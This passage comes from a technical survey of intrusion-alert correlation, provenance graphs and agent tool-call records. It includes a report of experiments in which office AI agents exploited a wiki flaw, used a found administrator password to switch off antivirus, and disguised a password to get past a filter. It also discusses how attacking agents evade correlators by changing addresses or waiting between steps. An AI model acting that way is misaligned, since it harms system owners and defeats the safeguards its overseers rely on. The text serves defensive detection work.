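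A sensor's silence is also evidence. Suppose alerts arrive on e1 and e3 but not on e2, and the sensor on W detects 70 percent of an intruder's reads of the credential file. Silence is then about 0.3 times as likely during an attack as at other times. The total ratio is 50 × 0.3 × 40 = 600, which gives an attack probability of about 6 percent. If no sensor is installed for that file, the missing alert is not evidence, and the probability is 17 percent again.

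This assumes that the correlator puts the three alerts in the same group. If an agent uses a new address or account for each step, and the correlator relies on addresses and accounts, it will treat the alerts as three separate cases with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4 percent. The SIEM contains all the evidence for a probability of 80 percent, but the correlator does not multiply the ratios. Even if agents made attacks ten times as common, the alert on e1 alone would give a probability of only about 5 percent.

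### From raw alerts to one report

*A Comprehensive Approach to Intrusion Detection Alert Correlation* (Valeur, Vigna and colleagues, 2004) divides correlation into ten components, which normalise the alerts, remove duplicates and other clutter, link what remains, and rank the result. Its running example is an attack on a Linux web server that four sensors monitor. Two sensors report the same port scan, in which the intruder tests which services the machine offers. Meanwhile, a worm that works only against Windows software attacks the server and fails. Two sensors report the exploit that gets the intruder in. A sensor on the machine then reports two attempts at a second exploit, which gives the intruder full control. The sensors produce seven alerts in total, including one for the worm, and the analyst should receive one high-priority report with three steps.

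Normalising means giving every alert the same format and each kind of attack the same name, because different sensor makers rarely use the same terms. The correlator also fills in missing details where it can. For example, an alert from a sensor on W may omit its target, which must be W. These steps remove no alerts, but the linking depends on them. On one set of test data, Valeur and colleagues' correlator found six multi-step attacks when each alert was labelled with its attack type, and none without the labels. On data from a US Air Force network it found none, although the data probably contained many. The alerts for scans lacked the addresses of the scanned machines, probably because somebody had made a mistake when exporting them.

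Duplicate alerts are the simplest clutter to remove. If two sensors report the same event with the same details within two seconds, the correlator merges the reports. How many alerts this removes depends on where the sensors are. It removed 28 percent of the alerts from a hacking competition where two sensors monitored most of the traffic, and none where there was only one sensor.

Many of the remaining alerts concern attacks that failed. Valeur and colleagues put two decoy machines on the internet for ten days and collected about 260,000 alerts. For each alert, their correlator tested whether the target had the flaw that the attack exploits. It marked 97 percent of the attacks as unsuccessful so that later stages would give them less weight.

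Marking failed attacks makes sense when worms cause most of them, but it is risky against an agent. JadePuffer's failed login and the repair 31 seconds later were among the most informative events in the attack, and each is hard to interpret without the other. A better rule is to keep a failed attempt in its group without counting it as progress towards D. The test also can't help with e3, because logging in with a valid password doesn't require a flaw.

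The correlator ranks alerts using a list of how important each machine is to the company. An administrator scores every service for secrecy, integrity and availability, and the kind of attack determines which score applies. An attack that reads data from D gets D's secrecy score, which should be high, while one that only crashes W gets W's availability score. These scores reflect one administrator's opinion, but they put an uncertain alert on the customer records ahead of a definite one on an empty test machine.

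Published figures for alert reduction are a poor guide to how well a correlator works. One component of the correlator built by Valeur and colleagues groups repeated attacks by the same source on the same target. It shrank the data from a student exercise by 99 percent because the students had made thousands of password guesses, but it reduced data with few repetitions much less. None of the data sets came with a list of correct groupings detailed enough to score each component, so the researchers checked the output by hand. A high reduction shows that a correlator merged many alerts, but not whether it merged the right ones, which depends on how it links them.

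### Linking alerts that look alike

Valdes and Skinner link alerts by how much their details resemble each other. The correlator compares each new alert with the groups it has already formed, one feature at a time: the attacker's address, the target, the kind of attack, the time and so on. Each feature gets a similarity between 0 (no match) and 1 (perfect match). It also gets an *expectation of similarity*, a weight for how much two alerts from the same attack should agree on that feature in this situation. If X is the existing group, Y the new alert and E_j the expectation for feature j, the overall similarity is

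SIM(X, Y) = Σ E_j × SIM(X_j, Y_j) / Σ E_j,

where both sums run over the features that X and Y have in common. The new alert joins the most similar group, as long as the similarity exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it starts a group of its own.

Lateral movement is awkward for this method, because the intruder's address changes even without any attempt to hide. In e1 the attack comes from an outside address and the target is W. In e3 it comes from W and the target is D. Valdes and Skinner solve this by treating a machine that an intruder has taken over as one of the attacker's own. After a successful e1, W belongs to the group both as a victim and as a possible attacker. With some invented numbers, comparing e3 with the group that contains e1 and e2 looks like this:

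| Feature | Expectation | Similarity if W is only a victim | Similarity if W is also an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's address | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Target | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kind of attack | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Time | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | | 0.35 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.6, e3 joins the group only if the correlator has recognised that the intruder controls W.

The staged attack on the online shop was a good test of this because it closely resembled e1, e2 and e3. The intruder stole a password file from the web server, took over a mail server, and logged in from there to the most important machine with a stolen password. The correlator reduced the 1,000 alerts to about 60, then joined the steps of the attack into one report, which listed the mail server among the attacker's machines. However, the correlator needed an alert showing that the takeover had succeeded. If every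 sensor on the example network misses e1, the correlator never adds W to the attacker's machines, and e3 stays on its own.

The method tolerates small differences between alerts. Over three weeks on a live network, Valdes and Skinner reduced 4,439 alerts to 604 groups. One group joined ten small probes sent over six days from two similar addresses. If an agent sent each probe from a different provider's network, the probes would get much lower similarity scores. The correlator can also require a minimum similarity on a feature and reject any match that falls short, however well the other features agree. A strict minimum on the attacker's address prevents many false groups, but it also lets an intruder break the link by changing address.

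### Linking steps that make other steps possible

Resemblance is only indirect evidence that two steps belong together. A more direct method checks whether the first step could have made the second possible. Cui (2002), who worked on this method with Peng Ning, defines it in *A Toolkit for Intrusion Alerts Correlation based on Prerequisites and Consequences*. An alert's *prerequisite* is what must be true for the reported attack to succeed, and its *consequence* is what may be true if the attack succeeds. The correlator links two alerts if the consequence of the earlier one satisfies at least part of the prerequisite of the later one.

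On the example network, the consequence of e1 is that the intruder runs code on W. Both e2 and e4 need this, so the correlator draws a link from e1 to each. The consequence of e2 is that the intruder holds the credential, which e3 needs, so the correlator links e2 to e3. The resulting small graph shows what the intruder seems to have done. It resembles the attack graph but contains only steps that set off an alert.

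These links don't depend on the outside address, so they hold however often the intruder changes it. This approach suits detecting an agent that acts in a new order on every run, because somebody only has to describe each kind of step once. A correlator that looks for complete scenarios is more limited. The one Valeur and colleagues built recognises two patterns. In the first, an intruder scans a machine, breaks in and then gains more rights on it. In the second, the victim of one attack becomes the source of the next. An agent that skips the scan because it already knows the flaw doesn't fit the first pattern.

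Valeur and colleagues criticise the method because somebody has to define the conditions by hand for every kind of alert, which takes a lot of work. The conditions are especially hard to define for an anomaly detector's alerts. "Unusual traffic from W to F" could be the trace of e4 or of a backup, and it has no obvious consequence.

A second criticism is that links may not distinguish real alerts from false ones. Cui conjectured that linked alerts are more often real than unlinked ones, and reported that the rate of false alerts dropped significantly after focusing on the linked ones. If that holds generally, an analyst can safely leave the unlinked alerts for later. Valeur and colleagues replied that nobody had shown this for ordinary networks. One alert's prerequisites can match another's consequences by accident, because a consequence is only something that may be true. If a false alert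 reports an exploit on W, and W's own software then reads the credential file and logs in to D, the three alerts form a perfect chain although there was no attack. The method also assumes that a real attack sets off more than one alert. If an agent set off only one, that alert would be left among the unlinked ones that nobody reads.

### How long to wait for the next step

Every correlator needs a limit on the time between two linked alerts. Valeur and colleagues allow 20 minutes between the steps of an attack and restart the timer whenever a new step arrives. A chain can therefore last for hours, as long as no gap exceeds 20 minutes.

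Short windows keep accidental chains rare. Suppose a company has 200 servers like W, and each of three kinds of alert goes off falsely on each server in one hour out of 100, independently of the others. The probability that all three go off on a given server in a given hour is one in a million. Across 200 servers, that happens about once every seven months. If the correlator instead accepts all three kinds of alert on the same server at any time in the same day, the probability rises to about 1 percent per server per day, and the company gets about two false chains a day.

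Wang, Liu and Jajodia point out in *An Efficient and Unified Approach to Correlating, Hypothesizing, and Predicting Intrusion Alerts* that a correlator with limited memory can only consider the alerts inside its window, and that an intruder who knows this can keep two attack steps out of the same window by waiting between them. If the window holds a fixed number of alerts instead of covering a fixed time, the intruder could also set off many harmless alerts between the two steps.

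The agents reported so far acted much too quickly to do this. JadePuffer went from a failed login to a repair in half a minute, well within a 20-minute window. Such speed leaves analysts too little time to respond, but it also makes the alerts easier to link. However, an agent can easily wait a day between e2 and e3 and still have the password, and its operator can have it work on a hundred other networks in the meantime.

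### Linking by position in the attack graph

If the company has an attack graph of its network, the correlator can assign each alert to a step on that graph and link two alerts if the graph contains a path from one step to the other. The conditions then describe this network, including which machines can connect and which flaws they have, rather than each kind of attack in general. An alert for an exploit against F links to e1 only if W can reach F and F has the flaw.

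This also lets the correlator work without a time window, because it needs to store only the latest alert for each step on the graph. The example network needs five entries, however many alerts arrive and however long the intruder waits. But the correlator can then link a false alert on e1 in March to an unrelated login in June. It should therefore give links less weight as they age, and delete the entry for e1 when somebody rebuilds W.

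The graph's greater advantage is that it can reveal a missing step. Suppose alerts arrive for e1 and e5 but not for e4. A correlator that uses only prerequisites and consequences cannot link the two alerts, because e5 requires control of F and no alert has that consequence. The attack graph shows that e4 is the only way to gain control of F, and that e4 requires only code on W from an earlier step. The correlator can therefore fill in e4 and connect all three steps. It can also list what the intruder could do next.

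The filled-in step is a hypothesis, and there are at least two other explanations. The alert on e5 may be false, in which case e4 never happened. Or the intruder may have reached F by a route that the graph does not contain, perhaps with a password from an old chat message. An analyst can check F for the trace that e4 should have left, a connection from W followed by a new process. If the trace is there, e4 happened and a sensor missed it. If it isn't, and e5 is real, the company's attack graph is missing a route to F.

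The inference becomes weaker as the number of routes grows. If the only alerts are on e1 and on some unexplained access to the customer records, the intruder could have gone through e2 and e3 or through e4 and e5, and the graph alone doesn't show which. A real network may offer hundreds of routes. The correlator could then use probabilities to fill in the most likely steps, but nobody has a good source for those probabilities.

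### Using alerts to correct the graph

Agiollo and colleagues sort the 73 papers in their review by how each one uses the graph and the sensors. Forty-six build the graph from alerts. Nineteen put knowledge from the graph into the sensor itself, for example as a new detection rule for one particular path. Twenty-nine use the graph to check or explain alerts after the sensor has raised them. The numbers add up to more than 73 because some papers do two of these things, though none does all three.

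This literature contains many papers, but their evidence is limited. Many tests use a data set from 2000 in which every multi-step attack has the same goal, flooding a target with traffic. The data set also lacks the network description that an attack graph normally needs. Of the 19 papers that build the graph into the sensor, only three explicitly support graphs with more than 100 nodes. In that group and in the one that checks alerts afterwards, about 90 percent of the papers use network sensors. These sensors make the mapping easier, but they can't register e2, which happens entirely inside W.

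The continuous cycle that Agiollo and colleagues propose would join all three uses. They illustrate it with an intruder who exploits an unknown flaw on a web server. The flaw has no signature, but a sensor detects unusual outgoing traffic from the server. The system marks the server in the attack graph as possibly under the intruder's control, works out which machines the intruder could reach from there, and tunes a sensor to monitor the paths to them. When the intruder moves on to the database, that sensor raises an alert. The system then adds the new path to the graph and the flaw to the list of known flaws. On the example network, this would correct the case in which e1 is missing from the graph because the company has fixed every known flaw on W. It would work only if the intruder left enough time for the update between the first and second steps.

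Their proof of concept uses three days of a five-day recording of traffic from a test network with 25 simulated users. They built a conventional attack graph from all the published flaws in the network's software, which contained 11,842 paths and took 32 seconds to compute. Limiting the graph to flaws that appear in the sensor's rules reduced it to 360 paths and the computing time to 0.37 seconds. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise attacks in the traffic, with an input feature showing, for each packet, whether the graph contained an attack path from sender to receiver. This feature raised accuracy by a little over one percentage point and the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, by about the same amount. When the classifier had few other features, the F1 score rose by up to four points.

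These results provide little evidence about detecting multi-step attacks. The recording contains many kinds of attack, but the experiments used only two, password guessing against a file-transfer service and attempts to overload a server, and neither is a multi-step attack. The classifier was almost 100 percent accurate in the best setting, but in most of the experiments the training and test data came from a random split of the same traffic, which makes high scores easier to reach.

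The smaller graph is much faster because it omits 97 percent of the paths. Agiollo and colleagues argue that most of the flaws it leaves out are impossible to exploit or don't affect the rest of the network. That is reasonable for intruders who repeat known attacks, but an agent that keeps trying might find one of the exceptions. In a second experiment, the system overruled the classifier and declared a packet harmless if the graph contained no path for it. This removed false alarms in the test, but it would also discard correct alarms wherever the graph is missing a path. Agiollo and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration and leave a thorough evaluation to later work.

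### Where links break in practice

Commercial correlators still have trouble with simple cases. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic AI Flow for Alert Correlation in Enterprise Networks*, found that Microsoft's managed detection service, which automatically groups a customer's alerts into incidents, often splits one attack into several incidents when an intruder targets several users from a single address. It also often opens a new incident when the same malware runs again on the same account. An agent is likely to act in both of these ways. If it controls W and tries its stolen password on three database accounts, the analyst may receive three minor incidents instead of one serious one.

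Their remedy is a second program that runs once a day and searches for addresses, file fingerprints and accounts that appear in more than one incident. A language model then interprets the matches and suggests new rules. On alerts from a real company, this method uncovered attacks lasting several days that the service had consistently missed. Their abstract does not report how many it found or how often it joined unrelated alerts. A daily run can catch a slow campaign, but if an agent finishes within an hour, the run only helps the investigation afterwards.

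Joining everything that shares an address or account would cause the opposite problem. A whole office may use the same internet address, and W's software logs in to D with the same account thousands of times a day. A link through that account would attach all of this legitimate traffic to the attack. A shared feature is stronger evidence when fewer machines or users share it. An unknown file that appears on only two machines in the company is strong evidence that the two cases are related, while an address that 5,000 employees use is almost no evidence. A correlator that gives every shared feature the same weight will split some attacks into separate cases and bury others in legitimate traffic.

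Clock differences between machines also make correlation harder, especially when the intruder is fast. JadePuffer created an account, and its first login with that account failed 12 seconds later. If the clocks of two machines differ by 15 seconds, the failed login can appear to come first, and a correlator that requires the right order will then not link the two events. Valdes and Skinner allow for small clock errors by barely reducing the similarity when two times almost match. An error of 15 seconds would seldom have changed the order of a human intruder's steps, but an agent can complete several steps in that time.

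A change of identity is the hardest of these problems, but the network limits what an intruder can change. On the example network, the agent can use a new outside address for every connection to W, but D accepts connections only from inside the company, so e3 has to come from W and W remains as a link. Many cloud services lack this protection because they accept a valid key from anywhere on the internet. An agent can read the key on W and log in with it from another machine. The credential is then the only link between e2 and e3, and the correlator can use it if one log identifies the key read on W and another identifies the key the service accepted. For passwords, logs usually record the account name but not where the password came from. Because of the same gap in the JadePuffer case, nobody could connect the theft of credentials on the first server to the login on the database.

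## Provenance graphs and tool-call records: tracing what caused what

An operating system can record some of the facts that were unknown in the JadePuffer case. Programs rely on it to read files, start other programs and open connections, so it can log each of these events. A *provenance graph* links the logged events to show which processes, files and connections caused or influenced others. An analyst who finds a suspicious login can trace it back to the process that made it and check which files that process had read.

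A provenance graph records what happened on a machine, including all the ordinary events as well as the intruder's. Unlike an attack graph, which maps what could happen, it doesn't depend on a list of known flaws. If an intruder gets into W through an unreported flaw, the graph still shows the web server starting a process that it doesn't normally start.

Suppose an intruder takes e1 and e2 on W and then connects to D. The log on W might contain the seven events below. One of them starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands. Each arrow points from a cause to what it influenced.

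| Time | Event on W | Edge in the provenance graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The web server starts up and reads the credential file | credential file → web server |
| 2 | A request arrives from an outside address (e1) | outside connection → web server |
| 3 | The web server starts a shell (e1) | web server → shell |
| 4 | The shell reads the credential file (e2) | credential file → shell |
| 5 | The web server adds a line to its log | web server → web log |
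| 6 | The shell sends data to D (the start of e3) | shell → connection to D |
| 7 | A backup program reads the web log | web log → backup program |

The file read at time 1 is routine, but the read of the same file at time 4 is suspicious because it came from a shell that started right after a request from outside.

### Tracing backwards from one event

*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2005) describes BackTracker, a program that finds everything that could have led to a suspicious file or process. The analyst chooses a starting point, and BackTracker reads the log backward from the end. It keeps a list of relevant objects (processes, files and connections), each with a time limit. When it reaches an event in which one object influenced a listed object before the listed object's limit, it adds the influencing object to the list, with the time of the event as its limit.

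BackTracker starts from the connection to D and skips event 7, because the backup program is not on the list. Event 6 adds the shell, with a limit of 6. BackTracker drops event 5, which influenced only the web log. Event 4 adds the credential file, event 3 adds the web server with a limit of 3, and event 2 adds the outside connection. BackTracker would also drop any request that reached the web server after time 3, because the shell was already running by then.

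King and Chen tested this on a honeypot that real intruders attacked in March 2003. For one attack, the log covered 24 hours and contained 155,344 objects. Backward tracing reduced them to 5,281, still too many to read, and filters cut that to 24. In a simulated attack on a much busier machine, tracing reduced 2.2 million objects to 717, and filters cut those to 56. Logging slowed that machine by 9 percent and produced 1.2 GB of data a day.

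One of the most effective filters hides files that programs read but did not change during the period. It reduced the 5,281 objects to 575. The filter is useful for finding out how an intruder got in, because an unchanged file usually contributed nothing. On the example network, however, it would hide the credential file and with it the only trace of e2. An analyst who wants to know what an intruder stole has to switch this filter off.

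### False dependencies

Much of what BackTracker found had nothing to do with the attack. One of the researchers had logged in several times that day to look for intruders, and the graph included those sessions. Every shell reads a shared history file when it starts and may write to it when it closes. This created a real dependency between the researcher's sessions and the intruder's, but it did not help explain the attack.

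Long-running programs cause a bigger problem. The web server on W may run for months as a single process. If it handled 50,000 requests before it started the shell, the time limit excludes none of them, and backward tracing returns all 50,000 as possible causes. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013) divide a long-running process into smaller units and log events by unit. On a web server, a unit could be the handling of one request, so the shell would have one outside request as its cause instead of 50,000. Lee and colleagues report much better accuracy with little slowdown. However, their technique requires analysing and modifying each program, and a company runs many.

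### From system events to attack stages

BackTracker can be used only after somebody notices the intrusion. *HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) uses the provenance graph to detect an attack in progress. It compares events with rules for attack techniques, based on ATT&CK. One rule matches a process that reads a sensitive file, but only if a possible break-in has already influenced that process.

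This resembles the correlation of alerts by prerequisites and consequences, but improves on it by also requiring a logged path of processes, files or connections from one step to the next. Three unrelated false alerts on W would no longer form a chain just because their descriptions match.

To limit false dependencies, HOLMES counts how many processes an intruder would have to take over separately to control a path through the provenance graph. If a web server starts a shell, the count is 1 because taking over the server is enough to control both. A backup program that reads the server's log but was started independently raises the count to 2. A lower count means a stronger link, and in the tests HOLMES ignored any link with a count above 3.

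HOLMES then gives each group of linked steps a score, using seven attack stages: initial compromise, establishing a foothold, gaining higher rights, internal reconnaissance, lateral movement, completing the mission and removing traces. The score is

S₁^w₁ × S₂^w₂ × … × S₇^w₇,

where Sᵢ is 2, 6, 8 or 10 depending on the most severe technique found in stage i, or 1 if there was none. The weights wᵢ rise from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. Applied to the example network, the published rules would give roughly these scores:

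| Steps so far | What HOLMES adds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | Outside data reaches the web server (2), which starts a shell (6) | 2^1.1 × 6^1.2 ≈ 18 |
| e1, e2 | The shell reads a sensitive file (6) | 18 × 6^1.4 ≈ 226 |
| e1, e2, e3 | The shell connects to another machine inside the company (6) | 226 × 6^1.5 ≈ 3,300 |

HOLMES raised an alarm at a score of 1,378 in its live test, so here it would raise one at e3. The method suits detecting attacks by agents because the order of the later stages doesn't change the score, and the links last as long as the graph is in memory instead of expiring after 20 minutes. But HOLMES can treat one attack as two if the intruder gets in at two places and no information flows between them. An agent that works on several entry points at once could therefore produce several low scores.

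HOLMES performed well for its time. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, professional testers carried out nine attacks on seven machines. The lowest attack score was 608 and the highest score for ordinary activity was 338, so a threshold between the two separated them perfectly. Milajerdi and colleagues had chosen that threshold using the same data, which makes perfect separation easier. They then ran HOLMES live for two weeks without knowing what the testers planned. They found no missed attacks but some false alarms, mostly caused by administrators logging in from unfamiliar addresses. They had raised the threshold for the live test to allow for lateral movement, so the earlier attack that scored 608, which the testers had not completed, would have fallen below it.

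The administrators caused false alarms because HOLMES added up everything they did after logging in. Milajerdi and colleagues suggest that HOLMES should stop treating their sessions as untrusted once they log in. That would remove the false alarms, but it would also remove the real ones whenever an intruder logs in with a stolen password.

### Learned detectors and missing records

Experts wrote the rules for HOLMES by hand. Many newer detectors instead learn what is normal from a period without attacks, then look for anomalies in the provenance graph. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) criticises these detectors for often mistaking unusual but legitimate work for an attack and for not explaining their alerts. It also argues that some published scores are inflated because the tests count large numbers of easily detected events, such as port scans, as successes.

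Their own detector, ProvAgent, learns how each named program, file or port usually behaves. It converts each one's name, actions, the timing of those actions and its neighbours in the graph into a list of numbers. Training makes these lists more similar for objects with the same identity and less similar for objects with different identities. If the web server on W starts to behave like a shell, its list no longer matches that of a web server, and the analyst can see from the alert which program it now resembles.

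Yan and colleagues report that ProvAgent outperformed six earlier detectors on public recordings of staged attacks. The strength of such evidence depends on the test, a problem that *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) addresses. ProvAgent could also have trouble with agents that a company runs itself, because an agent program's name is a poor guide to its behaviour. A web server does much the same thing every day, while one agent program may summarise contracts in the morning and write code in the afternoon.

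Every method so far assumes that the log is complete and that the intruder hasn't altered it. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 10,000 alerts at the security centre of a large internet company and found that missing events were a major cause of failed investigations. In one case, a program downloaded an archive containing a script disguised as a text file. Somebody renamed the file and ran it, but the log didn't record the Python program opening the script, so tracing backward from the alert ended at harmless programs. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the company's existing tool handled badly, so missing events are probably less common among alerts in general.

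Their system, SherAgent, has a language model search the logs step by step and use text such as file names and typed commands to fill the gaps. It solved 92.2 percent of cases in a controlled test, about 31 percentage points more than the company's earlier tool and 64 more than the best academic method. The earlier tool also used a language model, and human reviewers found that many of the reports it had counted as successes were plausible but false. In production, SherAgent has handled 53,849 alerts, with a success rate above 96 percent in daily spot checks of ten cases. A link that a language model infers from a file name is weaker evidence than one recorded in the log, so an analyst should be able to tell the two apart.

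A SherAgent investigation takes just under four minutes, which is too slow to interrupt a repair like JadePuffer's but fast enough to finish before many attacks end. In a random sample of 596 alerts, most attack chains had 3 to 10 links and most attacks lasted up to four hours.

### Joining an agent's records

If a company runs an agent itself, it can also record what the operating system can't, namely what somebody asked the agent to do and what the agent tried. A *tool-call record* contains each request that the model made to use a tool, with its details and the result. Five kinds of record together cover the path from a person's request to a login on another machine:

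| Record | Who or what writes it | What it contains | What joins it to the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The harness | The request and the person who sent it | The number of the agent's run |
| Tool call | The harness | The tool, the command and the result | The number of the process that it started |
| Process | The operating system | The program, its account and the files it read | The process number, machine and start time |
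| Network connection | A host sensor | Both addresses and ports, and the time | The addresses, ports and time |
| Credential use | The service that accepts the login | The account or key and where the login came from | |

Suppose the company has an agent on F that answers questions about sales, and D's log shows an unexpected login from F at 14:03. The sensor on F shows that process 4711 opened the connection. The process record shows that the harness started 4711, and the harness recorded it under the seventeenth tool call of run 82. That run began when somebody in the sales department asked for last quarter's figures. The analyst now knows which request led to the login and can read every command in between.

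A missing identifier breaks the path from a tool call to its effects. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so without a start time, process number 4711 could be any of several processes. If the tool runs on another machine, the harness has to pass the run number to that machine, or activity there can't be traced back to the run. The harness should also send its records to a separate machine immediately, because an agent with a command line may be able to change records stored on its own machine.

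Analysts probably lose the link most often when agents share a *service account*, which belongs to a program instead of a person. If 30 agents on F use the same service account for D, every login in D's log has the same account name and comes from the same machine. The port number may still distinguish the agents, but many companies route such requests through a shared program that keeps a few connections to D open, so the agents share port numbers too. The analyst then can't tell which of the 30 agents sent a given query in D's log.

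Giving each run its own credential, valid for perhaps an hour, solves this. D's log then identifies the run even if every record in between is missing, and the company can block one agent without stopping the other 29. Misuse is also easier to spot. If the agent on F finds W's credential and logs in with it, D's log shows that credential being used from F, which should never happen.

Tool-call records separate one run from another, much as Lee and colleagues separate one request from another, but false dependencies remain within each run. The harness sends the model everything that has happened so far in the run, so each tool call could depend on any earlier result. If an agent reads 40 documents and then searches for passwords, the record shows that all 40 came first, but not which of them prompted the search. The model may give a reason, but that doesn't prove what caused the search.

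### Office agents that took attack steps

These records also matter when no intruder is involved. In *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, describes three of its experiments. It built a network for an imaginary company and gave agents routine office tasks. The agents' standing instructions didn't mention security but pressured them to succeed.

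In the first experiment, a lead agent passed research tasks to analyst agents, which could run code and log in to the company's wiki. A user asked for a fact found only on a page restricted to administrators. The wiki denied access, and the analyst reported this. The lead agent, which had instructions not to accept refusals, demanded that the analyst exploit a flaw. The analyst found a secret key in the wiki's source code, used it to pose as an administrator and read the page.

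In the second, an agent that ran a backup server received a request to download a malicious file, and the antivirus software blocked the download. The agent tried to switch the software off but lacked the rights, so it searched the server, found an administrator's password in a script, and used it to switch off the software and complete the download. This is close to e2 followed by the use of the stolen credential.

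In the third, a user told two agents to publish a social media post that included a password, and a filter blocked it. In some runs, the agents disguised the password until the filter no longer detected it.

Irregular's evidence shows that agents can do these things, but not how often, because it includes neither the number of runs nor any rates. Its summary claims a "meaningful fraction of runs", but the full report notes that the agents in the second and third experiments mostly refused. Those two experiments also began with a malicious user, so the summary's claim that nobody used adversarial prompts fits only the first. The researchers had placed the key and the administrator's password where an agent could find them. Irregular doesn't name the models, though the Irish Examiner's *'Exploit every vulnerability'* reports that they were publicly available systems from Google, X, OpenAI and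 Anthropic.

The wiki experiment also shows the problem with shared accounts, because all the analyst agents had the same user name and password. The wiki's log could show a refused request and then an administrator's session, but an investigator couldn't tell from the account name which analyst was responsible or whose question had started it. The tool-call record would contain the whole sequence, including the lead agent's demands.

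Irregular concludes that ordinary defences fail against such agents because the agents act through channels they are allowed to use. That conclusion is fair for the defences in the experiments, such as the antivirus software and the filter for outgoing posts. But the imaginary company had no provenance-graph detector, which could have linked the script containing the password to the process that switched off the antivirus software.

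### Trusting the agent or alerting on outcomes

In their normal work, agents start shells, download software and read hundreds of files in a few minutes, which sets off many rules that experts wrote to catch intruders. Exempting the agent and every process it starts is the easiest way to stop these false alarms, but it would also suppress any alert about the backup agent's use of the administrator's password, or about an intruder who had taken control of the agent.

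HOLMES had the same problem with web servers, which legitimately read sensitive files when they start. It measured how much data normally flowed from the file to the server and raised an alert only above that amount, because exempting those reads altogether would have missed a second read by a compromised server. On W, this could catch e2 even if the intruder made the web server read the credential file itself instead of starting a shell.

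Elastic, a company that sells security software, recommends a similar compromise for agents in a post about the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Defenders should tune out noisy activity, such as repeated software installations, on the machines where it is normal. They should keep alerts on outcomes even when the process belongs to an approved agent. Elastic lists four such outcomes:

- A service that processes outside data starts a shell, a downloader or a decoder.
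- A process collects credentials from files or from the settings of other programs.
- Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to list the secrets of a cloud service.
- A new program, or one connected with an agent, contacts an unusual address.

Elastic's published rules include "GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files" for the second outcome and "GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain" for the fourth. Detecting the third outcome requires logs from the cloud service as well as the machine, because a credential stolen on one is often used on the other. Elastic doesn't claim that its rules cover every variant of the Hugging Face attack or a harness built to evade them. To demonstrate how a language model can join the alerts, Elastic used invented data modelled on public reports, so the demonstration doesn't show how many false alarms a real company would get.

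There could be many false alarms, because agents also read credentials for legitimate reasons. If a company has 50 agents that each do 40 runs a day, and every run reads its own credential once, a rule that raises an alert whenever an agent reads a credential produces 2,000 alerts a day. A better rule raises an alert only if the credential differs from the one the company issued for that run. If one run in 500 reads a different credential for a harmless reason, that leaves four alerts a day, which an analyst can check. The better rule requires the company to give each run its own credential and to keep the tool-call records.

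Exempting an agent completely is therefore hard to justify on any machine where it could reach credentials that aren't its own. On the example network, the rule on credentials would raise an alert at e2, when there is still time to prevent e3.

### Agents on somebody else's machines

A company attacked by an outside agent has none of the harness's records, because the prompt and tool calls are on the intruder's machines or with the model provider. The victim's provenance graph starts with the first connection to W. It can't show the agent's goal, the plans it dropped before trying them, or whether a person approved each step. Two connections from different addresses may belong to the same run, but the victim's logs may not link them.

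The graph also ends where data leaves the company. If the agent sends a cloud key from W to its own machine and logs in to the cloud service from there, HOLMES would have no recorded path between the theft and the login, so it would treat them separately. The key may then be the only link between them, as in alert correlation.

Similar gaps appear when a company uses an agent that runs on a supplier's machines. The company can log what the agent does to the company's files and accounts, but only the supplier has the tool-call records. Unless the contract gives the company access to those records, an analyst may find a login from the supplier's address and be unable to tell which request caused it.

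In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could inspect the requests to its model, while the victims held the records of processes and logins inside their networks. King and Chen pointed out that even linking the two ends of a single connection requires both computers to cooperate. To reconstruct a whole attack like GTG-1002's, the model provider and each victim would have to match individual commands by time and content.

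## Predicting the next step from past attacks

A *sequence model* estimates which of the available steps an intruder will probably take next. Provenance graphs and attack graphs don't show this. Analysts fit this statistical model to records of past attacks to capture which steps tend to follow which. If its forecasts are good, a defender who detects e1 can protect the most likely next target first.

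### Counting what came next

Suppose the company on the example network has records of ten past intrusions. Eight followed the path e1, e2, e3 and two followed e1, e4, e5. The model therefore forecasts that e1 will be followed by e2 with probability 0.8 and by e4 with probability 0.2. After the next alert on e1, the company would change the credential on W before it inspected F.

This model is a *Markov chain*, which assumes that the next step depends only on the current one. If n_ij is the number of times that step j came directly after step i, the forecast probability of j after i is

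a_ij = n_ij / Σ_k n_ik,

where the sum covers every step k that came after i. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole chain. For e1, e2, e3 it is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, because every intruder who took e2 went on to e3.

Ten intrusions are too few for a precise forecast. Even if they are a fair sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that continue with e2 runs from about 0.49 to 0.94. They are probably not a fair sample, because the company can count only the intrusions it noticed. Suppose its sensors detect 80 percent of intrusions that use the credential and 20 percent of those that go through F. The eight and two it counted would then come from about ten intrusions of each kind, so the right forecast would be 0.5.

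The counts also reflect the network as it was when the past attacks happened. If the company has since removed the credential from W, e2 is impossible, but the model will still forecast it with probability 0.8 until somebody corrects the model.

A new sequence of steps causes a different problem. If the stolen credential doesn't work, an intruder may turn to F and go e1, e2, e4, e5. No past intruder went from e2 to e4, so the model gives this chain a probability of zero. The usual fix is *smoothing*, which adds a small number to every count. Adding one to the counts for e3 and e4 after e2 changes them from 8 and 0 to 9 and 1, so e4 gets a probability of 0.1. But that probability comes from the analyst's choice to add one, not from evidence in the records.

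### Inferring the step from the alerts

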